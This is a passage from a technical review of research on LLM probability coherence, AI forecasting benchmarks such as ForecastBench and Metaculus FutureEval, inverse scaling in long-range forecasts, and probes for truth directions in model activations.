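Andrews and Sarkar tested how easily a prompt disturbs GPT-OSS-120B's coherence by inserting a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent, and the worst raised the profit about tenfold. One of the two most harmful notes expressed a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. It may have pulled the model's answers toward 70%, which would make them less coherent. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%. If it moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, it gives 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%.

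The model's probabilities were also less consistent on questions with tighter logical links. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised the bettor's profit by 0.0024, more than the profit on the original test. Extra questions can only raise this profit, because they give the bettor more bets to choose from. The researchers therefore also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still gave a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

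Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and entertainment. When the questions were asked in separate chats, nearly every combination of model and probability rule produced violations in more than half of the cases. Within one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats. That seems right, but it also makes the single-chat result weak evidence about how a model represents the world. If a model has already given rain a 60% probability in the same chat, it only has to subtract to give a dry day 40%, even if it made up the 60%.

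There is also evidence that some incoherence arises when a model reports its probabilities. In one of the first tests of this kind, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on the same day in England. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

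The models' answers tended to give a positive number instead of zero, as people's answers do. One explanation from psychology is that people shift every estimate toward 50%. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, but it states 0.8 times each figure plus 0.1. Its answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that something like this happens in language models, but their data don't settle it, since a rival explanation based on random noise fits about as well.

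### Probabilities that depend on a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a law that takes more reasoning to satisfy. In one question, the Vigoum Gazette and two other sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The Gazette says it won't. It may be a careful source or a careless one, and the model has to judge which from the sources' reports and track records. The law of total probability says that the chance of closure is the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. With the correct figures for this question,

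0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the chance that the Gazette is careful, and 0.114 and 0.374 are the chances of closure if it is careful and if it is careless.

Potash asked a model for each of these numbers in a separate call and then compared its direct answer *p* with *D*, the total that its other answers imply. The residual is the gap between them in log-odds:

*r* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*D* / (1 − *D*)).

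If a model directly estimates a probability as 0.35 but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is about 0.20. On this scale, the gap between 1% and 2% is about as large as the gap between 33% and 50%. A model can have a residual of zero even if its probabilities are wrong, because the test only compares its answers with one another.

A residual can be large because the model holds conflicting judgments or because its answers wobble with the wording. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". The spread among the three residuals measures the wobble, which Potash calls rewording noise. Averaging over the wordings removes most of it, and a formula subtracts the rest:

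persistent residual² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − noise² / 3.

Suppose that on every question one model's residuals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and another's are 0.4, −0.4 and 0. On the first wording alone, the two look about equally incoherent. But the first model's persistent residual is about 0.40, and the second's is 0, because its errors cancel out. (The formula gives a negative number for the second model, which Potash replaces with zero.)

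| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
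| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points from the total that its other answers implied, compared with 6.1 points for Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from variation between repeated answers, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini's mostly persists. However, the estimates of the persistent part are based on only 83 comparisons, and the 95% intervals for these two models overlap (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and 0 to 0.25 for GLM).

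Most of the incoherence appeared when models had to estimate probabilities themselves. On simpler questions that stated every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On questions with multi-part claims and verbal descriptions such as "almost always correct", the mean residual ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with residuals below 0.1. Part of this is automatic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree by 1 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.5 or more. The residual is still a useful warning because a user can compute it without knowing the truth, but a user can't tell from it which route to trust. The implied total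 was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model.

In Potash's tests, longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and wordings of a question that drew more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers. Some reasoning may still be better than none, since Filbry and colleagues found that models updated their probabilities on new evidence much more accurately with reasoning switched on. This is compatible with Potash's finding because all of Potash's models already reasoned to some extent.

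### Coherent probabilities can be badly wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent, since a distribution can put all its weight on one outcome, but would lose a fortune. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found similar overconfidence in an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. When asked how confident it was in its answers, the model gave probabilities close to 1 for almost all of them. It therefore did well on a check that multiplies the probabilities of two steps, because 1 × 1 = 1, even though its confidence was badly out of line with its accuracy. It did poorly on another check because it also gave probabilities close to 1 to rival answers to the same question, and these added up to about 6 on average.

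Well-calibrated answers can also be incoherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example, restated here in terms of weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model always correctly gives rain a probability of 0% or 100%. Asked in a separate chat for the probability that the day will be dry, it always says 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 50% on dry days and 150% on rainy days. Kato concludes that passing a coherence check shows only that a model has not been refuted.

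For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. In the first example, where rain has 60% and a dry day 50%, we can lower both by five points. If it rains, the average Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.2025, and if it stays dry, it falls from 0.305 to 0.3025. The gain is only 0.0025 either way, and it grows with the square of the excess over 100%, so removing small contradictions improves accuracy very little.

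*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, forecast events that had already happened but were too recent to be in their training data. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. A pair of answers like 50% and 60% was enough to fail.

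More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. The correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Brier scores correlated slightly less with errors on MMLU, the exam in academic subjects (0.55 and 0.38). The correlation with inconsistency varied a lot between checks. It was 0.92 and 0.71 for the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have exaggerated the correlation.

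They then built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to make the adjustments, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one on negation, so a model can become more consistent on most of them without learning anything.

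*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The study started with forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with the help of news searches. Replacing each group of forecasts with the nearest coherent group lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%, and using a language model not trained for the task to reconcile them perfectly made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten forecasts of the same event lowered it by 6.6%. The best method, a small model trained to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one, lowered it by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so some of the improvement may have little to do with coherence. Contradictions between forecasts seem most useful as a sign that some of the reasoning needs to be checked again.

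That is a reason to be cautious about training models for coherence alone. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, proposes a training penalty based on de Finetti's theorem. A model could avoid such a penalty by becoming dogmatic, unless its training also rewarded accuracy.

### Whether more capable models are more coherent

The clearest evidence on model size comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model gives the remark "I prefer reading social observers" four times the probability when the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen as when it is Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the remark should multiply the model's odds on Austen over Shakespeare by four. Over 6,460 cases, the paper compared the change in odds implied by each model's own probabilities with the change the model actually made.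 The correlation between the two rose with size in all five model families, apart from one reversal among the GPT-2 models. For Llama 3 models, it was 0.66 with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 with 8 billion.

This measure is lenient, however, because a model that always moved its log-odds a third as far as it should would get a perfect correlation. The models did move too little, with a fitted slope of 0.38 for the smaller Llama and 0.46 for the larger, where 1 would be correct. All the models were base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

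Other studies disagree about whether larger models are more coherent, partly because they test different rules. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller violations in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and in LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Matta and colleagues found no clear relation between size and most of their coherence measures across nine models. They also found that post-training on human preferences made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 15% worse at combining the probabilities of two steps. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated a combination of two events as more likely than one of them in 5% of cases, and the larger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. But all three failed about 30% of the tests of whether their probabilities moved in the right direction as a "dose" increased.

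The two newest rankings are weaker evidence than their correlations suggest. Andrews and Sarkar compared coherence with accuracy on the same questions, as did Potash, rather than with an index of general capability. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the 0.91 correlation among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models at about 0.75 to 0.97. Ranking Potash's seven models by mean residual and by error gives a correlation of 0.79, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, although ten of the 15 come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

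The models' coherence ranking also doesn't closely follow their capability. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and much stronger in general. Andrews and Sarkar ran each model at its default reasoning setting and didn't test whether the ranking would hold under a different prompt, which matters because even a remark about coffee can change the scores. Potash's results fit two rough groups better than a ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but those three were statistically indistinguishable from one another. The comparison of Opus with Haiku is the most informative, since the same developer built both and they ran at the same reasoning setting. Opus's mean residual was a third of Haiku's. This fits the idea that larger models are more coherent, but it is only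 one pair, and Anthropic hasn't published either model's size.

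## Scoring a model's forecasts of real events

Researchers have to wait for the outcome to tell an informed forecast from a consistent guess, because both can pass a coherence check. Forecasting tests a model's picture of the world in a way that a recall quiz can't, because the answers aren't in the training text. To forecast well whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual next month, for example, a model needs to know roughly what conditions are like there, how often riots happen and what tends to set them off, and it has to turn that knowledge into a sensible probability.

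Researchers could get results sooner by asking about events that are over but too recent to be in a model's training text. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on this method because published training cut-off dates are often estimates and post-training can add newer information. A search tool can also reveal the answer by returning an article published after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and its searches may have returned articles published after the forecast date.

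### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids leaks by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, releases a new set every two weeks, now with 500 questions. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from four sites where people bet on events or forecast them. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data on conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia tables. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

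In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's had 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. That model's prompt included the current market forecast, and the best model without it scored 0.136. Models trained with more compute did better, with a correlation of −0.67 between compute and Brier score. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the upper end of the 95% interval was almost a thousand times the lower end.

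Models released in 2026 can't forecast the events of 2024, so they and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error of each forecast. For a market question, the estimate is the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster has an average squared error of 0.06 on questions where the market's was 0.05, and another has 0.17 on questions where the market's was 0.20. The first has the lower raw error, but their adjusted scores are +0.01 and −0.03, so the second ranks higher.

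### From GPT-4 to the parity report

The table shows the best AI entry in three successive reports. The first uses raw Brier scores and the other two use adjusted ones.

| Report | Best AI entry | Its score | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview), tied with a system from the company Cassi AI | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.017 |

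Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published the October figures in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 0.131. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters around November 2026. The median member of the public, who had ranked second in 2024, had fallen to 22nd by October. The January figures are from *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds.

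The gap between superforecasters and AI systems is a better guide to progress than the scores themselves, which can change even when the forecasts don't. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported a Brier Index, which is (1 − √*B*) × 100 for a Brier score *B*, so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen.

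In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

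A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, since a test with few questions can miss a modest difference. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that its comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results from it by early December.

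### A contest with new human forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the old baseline by hiring professional forecasters for each season of its FutureEval tournament. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026, ten professionals and 173 bots, automated forecasters built on language models, forecast 99 questions in common, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and, on most question types, used the median of their forecasts as the bot team's answer.

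For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

If the bots forecast 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. An average score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
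| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20.03 means that, on average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of −0.26 means they gave it over 99% of the professionals' probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, and the last interval in the table is calculated from that value using a standard approximation. The bots could still be about 6 points behind or ahead, but a deficit as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

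Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Pooling forecasts therefore seems to help bots more than professionals, provided the pool is selective. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the question, but several of its objections in *Not So Fast* are reasonable. It objects that the Institute compared improving AI systems with people who worked largely alone and forecast only once, two years earlier. The objection about working alone is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine days. The objection about old forecasts is correct,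 but the FutureEval results suggest that new human forecasts wouldn't change the comparison much. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as reporting that its professionals had won every season by a large margin, but that was no longer true once the spring results came out in September.

Good Judgment also objects that many market questions amount to data lookups, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The Institute had presented market questions as a test of judgment about novel, one-off events, where people might keep an advantage. If many of them depend mainly on climate records or sports statistics, a lead on them is weaker evidence of that kind of judgment. The lead still reflects accurate forecasting, and the superforecasters faced the same mix of questions. FutureEval also has many data questions, including one on the average American gasoline price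 in a given month.

The best-supported objection is that systems copy market prices. Prompts for market questions include a recent price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Because markets are accurate, a model that copies the price can score well without being able to forecast the events itself.

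*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each entry's forecasts with the market price. The difficulty adjustment subtracts the market's error, so submitting the market price scores zero and a negative score beats the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because the adjustment uses a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it.

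Cassi's system, at −0.022, and the superforecasters, at −0.017, came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Parity on market questions therefore means that Cassi's system and the superforecasters add about the same small amount to a price that other people produced. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, estimates that the models' contribution was near zero across 25 rounds and did not increase as models grew, while the superforecasters' was far higher. The preprint appeared in June, before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters.

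The same price helps weaker models a great deal. Dominus found that in the Institute's own model runs, the median score was 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Models are also improving without the price. Bastani and colleagues found that on the leaderboard that withholds prices, the best models' Brier scores on market questions were falling by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate on the leaderboard that shows prices.

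Finally, the leading entries are systems built around models. According to Bastani and colleagues, xAI gave Grok a web search tool and a programming tool and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model settle on an answer. If the result is far from the market price, a model reviews it. That step alone improved the Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half of the gap to the superforecasters at the time. People also search the web and pool their forecasts, so the comparison isn't unfair to them. But the parity claim applies to systems, so it is weaker evidence about what a single model knows.

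Metaculus separates the two by running many models with the same short prompt. In spring 2026, the best of these 65 bots used GPT-5.1 and came 18th out of 173. A similar bot had come second out of 96 in mid-2025, so specialised systems have pulled ahead. In all eight pairs that differed only in reasoning effort, the bot that reasoned more did better. Newer models didn't always do better, though, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5.1. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models trail the specialised systems by about six months.

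AI systems that match human forecasters on ordinary questions may still do worse on harder ones. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Institute found AI systems significantly worse than humans on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. In 2024, models also did badly on questions about pairs of events, where their probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Human and AI forecasters also share some blind spots. According to Alexander, both have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, though it has since solved one.

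### Scoring a whole distribution

All ForecastBench questions have yes/no answers. Merrill and colleagues show that this can hide a serious kind of error by asking for a range of outcomes instead and scoring it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Suppose a forecast covers the number of measles cases next month. For any threshold *z*, let *F*(*z*) be the forecast's probability that the number will be *z* or lower. Once we know the true number *y*, every threshold becomes a yes/no question with a known answer, and the forecast has a squared error on each. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

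CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where 1[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is simply the distance from that number to the truth, so the score is in cases, dollars or whatever the forecast measures.

The two scores disagree in this invented example. Two forecasters each give a few possible case counts. The yes/no question is whether there will be more than 150 cases, and the true number turns out to be 200.

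| Forecast | 100 cases | 200 cases | 2,000 cases | Chance of more than 150 | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 25 |
| Bold | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 0.04 | 292 |

The bold forecast scores much better on the yes/no question. For thresholds between 100 and 200, it also has the smaller error, 0.2² × 100 = 4 against 0.5² × 100 = 25. But for thresholds between 200 and 2,000, it gives only a 60% chance that the number is below the threshold, when in fact it is below all of them. This adds 0.4² × 1,800 = 288 to its CRPS. The yes/no score doesn't reflect this error, because 200 and 2,000 are both more than 150. If the bold forecast's top figure had been 300, its CRPS would have been 20, and it would have won on both scores.

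### Where more capable models forecast worse

Merrill and colleagues used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations grow and sometimes collapse, to test models without any risk of leaks. Computer players start a game, and a program freezes it partway and writes a report on the state of the world. Models then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or territory at seven later points, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers compared each model's average score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Below, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

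The rank correlation for CRPS was +0.67 at the nearest point and −0.42 at the furthest. On yes/no questions about the same worlds, it was +0.45. The difference persisted when the researchers derived yes/no forecasts from the models' percentiles, so the question format didn't cause it. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation was +0.50 for these yes/no forecasts and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts. The negative correlation came from the 90th percentile, which more capable models set higher as they followed a growing trend. Their 10th percentiles hardly differed from those of less capable models.

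Games are complicated, so Merrill and colleagues isolated the cause with 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission and cases fall. They gave models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a control where growth was linear before the same kind of crash, it was +0.61, so crashes alone don't cause the problem. The researchers didn't test explosive growth that never breaks, where bold extrapolation would presumably score well.

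Their four Llama 3.1 models (two sizes, each before and after post-training) then continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series without a crash. The table shows the average CRPS at 210 days, excluding the most extreme tenth of series at each end.

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
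| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. The versions differed little at 16 days. The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the largest errors are absurd, but the models were given only numbers and could not have taken that limit into account.

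Real data gave similar results. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices after 2005 and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend had broken, so the results don't show how often the problem arises. The measles test is fairer because it covers all 1,339 combinations of American state and season from 1928 to 1962 with usable records, whether or not the outbreak was severe. Models saw 12 weeks of cases. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03. The negative long-range correlation is fragile, because removing three Mistral models shrank the 16-week figure from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

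Influenza showed no inversion. The correlation was +0.14 across 50 recent regional seasons and +0.22 for explosive historical epidemics, though the second test included only seven models. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted this kind of result if explosive growth, rather than disease data in general, triggered the inversion. Even the historical flu epidemics typically overshot only about threefold.

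Telling models what the numbers represented, which could lead them to expect an epidemic to end, helped, but unevenly. When models were given the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, though some of that may be recall, since their training data includes a great deal about how the pandemic went. The house-price correlation also rose above zero, and the measles and simulated-epidemic figures improved by smaller amounts. The hyperinflation correlation didn't change, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

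These models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, whereas many other cases of inverse scaling come from distractions. But the results don't quite show that more capable models have a worse sense of what could happen. Outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time in the game and 21% for measles at 16 weeks, so the upper percentiles were usually too low. More capable models came closer to 90%. Their worse CRPS must therefore come from the cases in which they overshot by enough to dominate the average. Because the CRPS counts errors in cases or dollars, a few wild forecasts can give a model a worse average score even if it is better on most series. Merrill and colleagues regard those overshoots as the failure worth measuring. They are right when forecasts go straight into a budget or a hospital plan, but a person who reads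 the forecasts first would throw out the most absurd ones.

Nobody has yet shown how common such failures are in forecasts of current events. About a quarter of the questions that FutureEval gave to both bots and professionals in spring 2026 asked for a number. But Metaculus sets bounds on the answers and rejects forecasts that fall almost entirely outside them, so the worst overshoots are never scored. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

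## Looking for a representation of truth inside the model

A model can encode information that it doesn't use in its answer, as in the hyperinflation forecasts, and scoring only the answer misses this. Researchers therefore also study a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. If true and false statements reliably produce different activations, the network distinguishes them, whatever it writes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that this distinction is clearer and more general in larger models.

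### How a probe finds a truth direction

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in that space that separates the points for true statements from those for false ones.

To find a representation of truth, researchers first collect hundreds of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They run each through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. They then look for a direction in the space of activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation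 of the true ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the two groups as cleanly as possible. Marks and Tegmark warn that logistic regression can tilt the direction away from truth to avoid interference from another property of the sentences.

To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products, with a high total meaning "true". The important test uses statements unlike those in the training set, either on other topics or with a "not" in them. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which here measures how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones.

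In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers. The first tracks whether the sentence is true, and the second tracks how closely the two places are associated, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

| Statement | Activation | Score, direction from plain statements (2, 4) | Score, direction from all four (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
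| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction from the two plain statements is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies both plain statements correctly but both negations incorrectly, because it depends mostly on association. The direction from all four statements gives no weight to association and classifies all four correctly.

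Now suppose a larger model represents truth with ±3 and association with ±1. The direction from the plain statements is then (6, 2), which gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 6 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 16 and "Paris is not in France" a score of −16. The probe now classifies negated statements correctly without having been trained on any, because the activations vary more with truth than with association.

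### The evidence that truth becomes more abstract with size

Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on statements about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

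Transfer between topics also improved. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method the researchers used. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is the strongest result in the paper.

The researchers also checked whether the models use these directions. They added a direction to the activations for a false translation and measured how far the model moved toward calling it true. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true translations. The difference-of-means direction from number comparisons had an effect of 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But a direction from text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, with no true or false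 claims, had effects of 0.70 and 0.68 in the same two models. If adding a direction changes a model's answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the direction represents truth.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward truth, so it isn't obvious why a model would keep track of which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, detecting one helps a model predict the next. For instance, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a sentence claiming that the moon landing was a hoax.

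They tested this with a very small network and four-token texts, each made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a share ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. With very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the network

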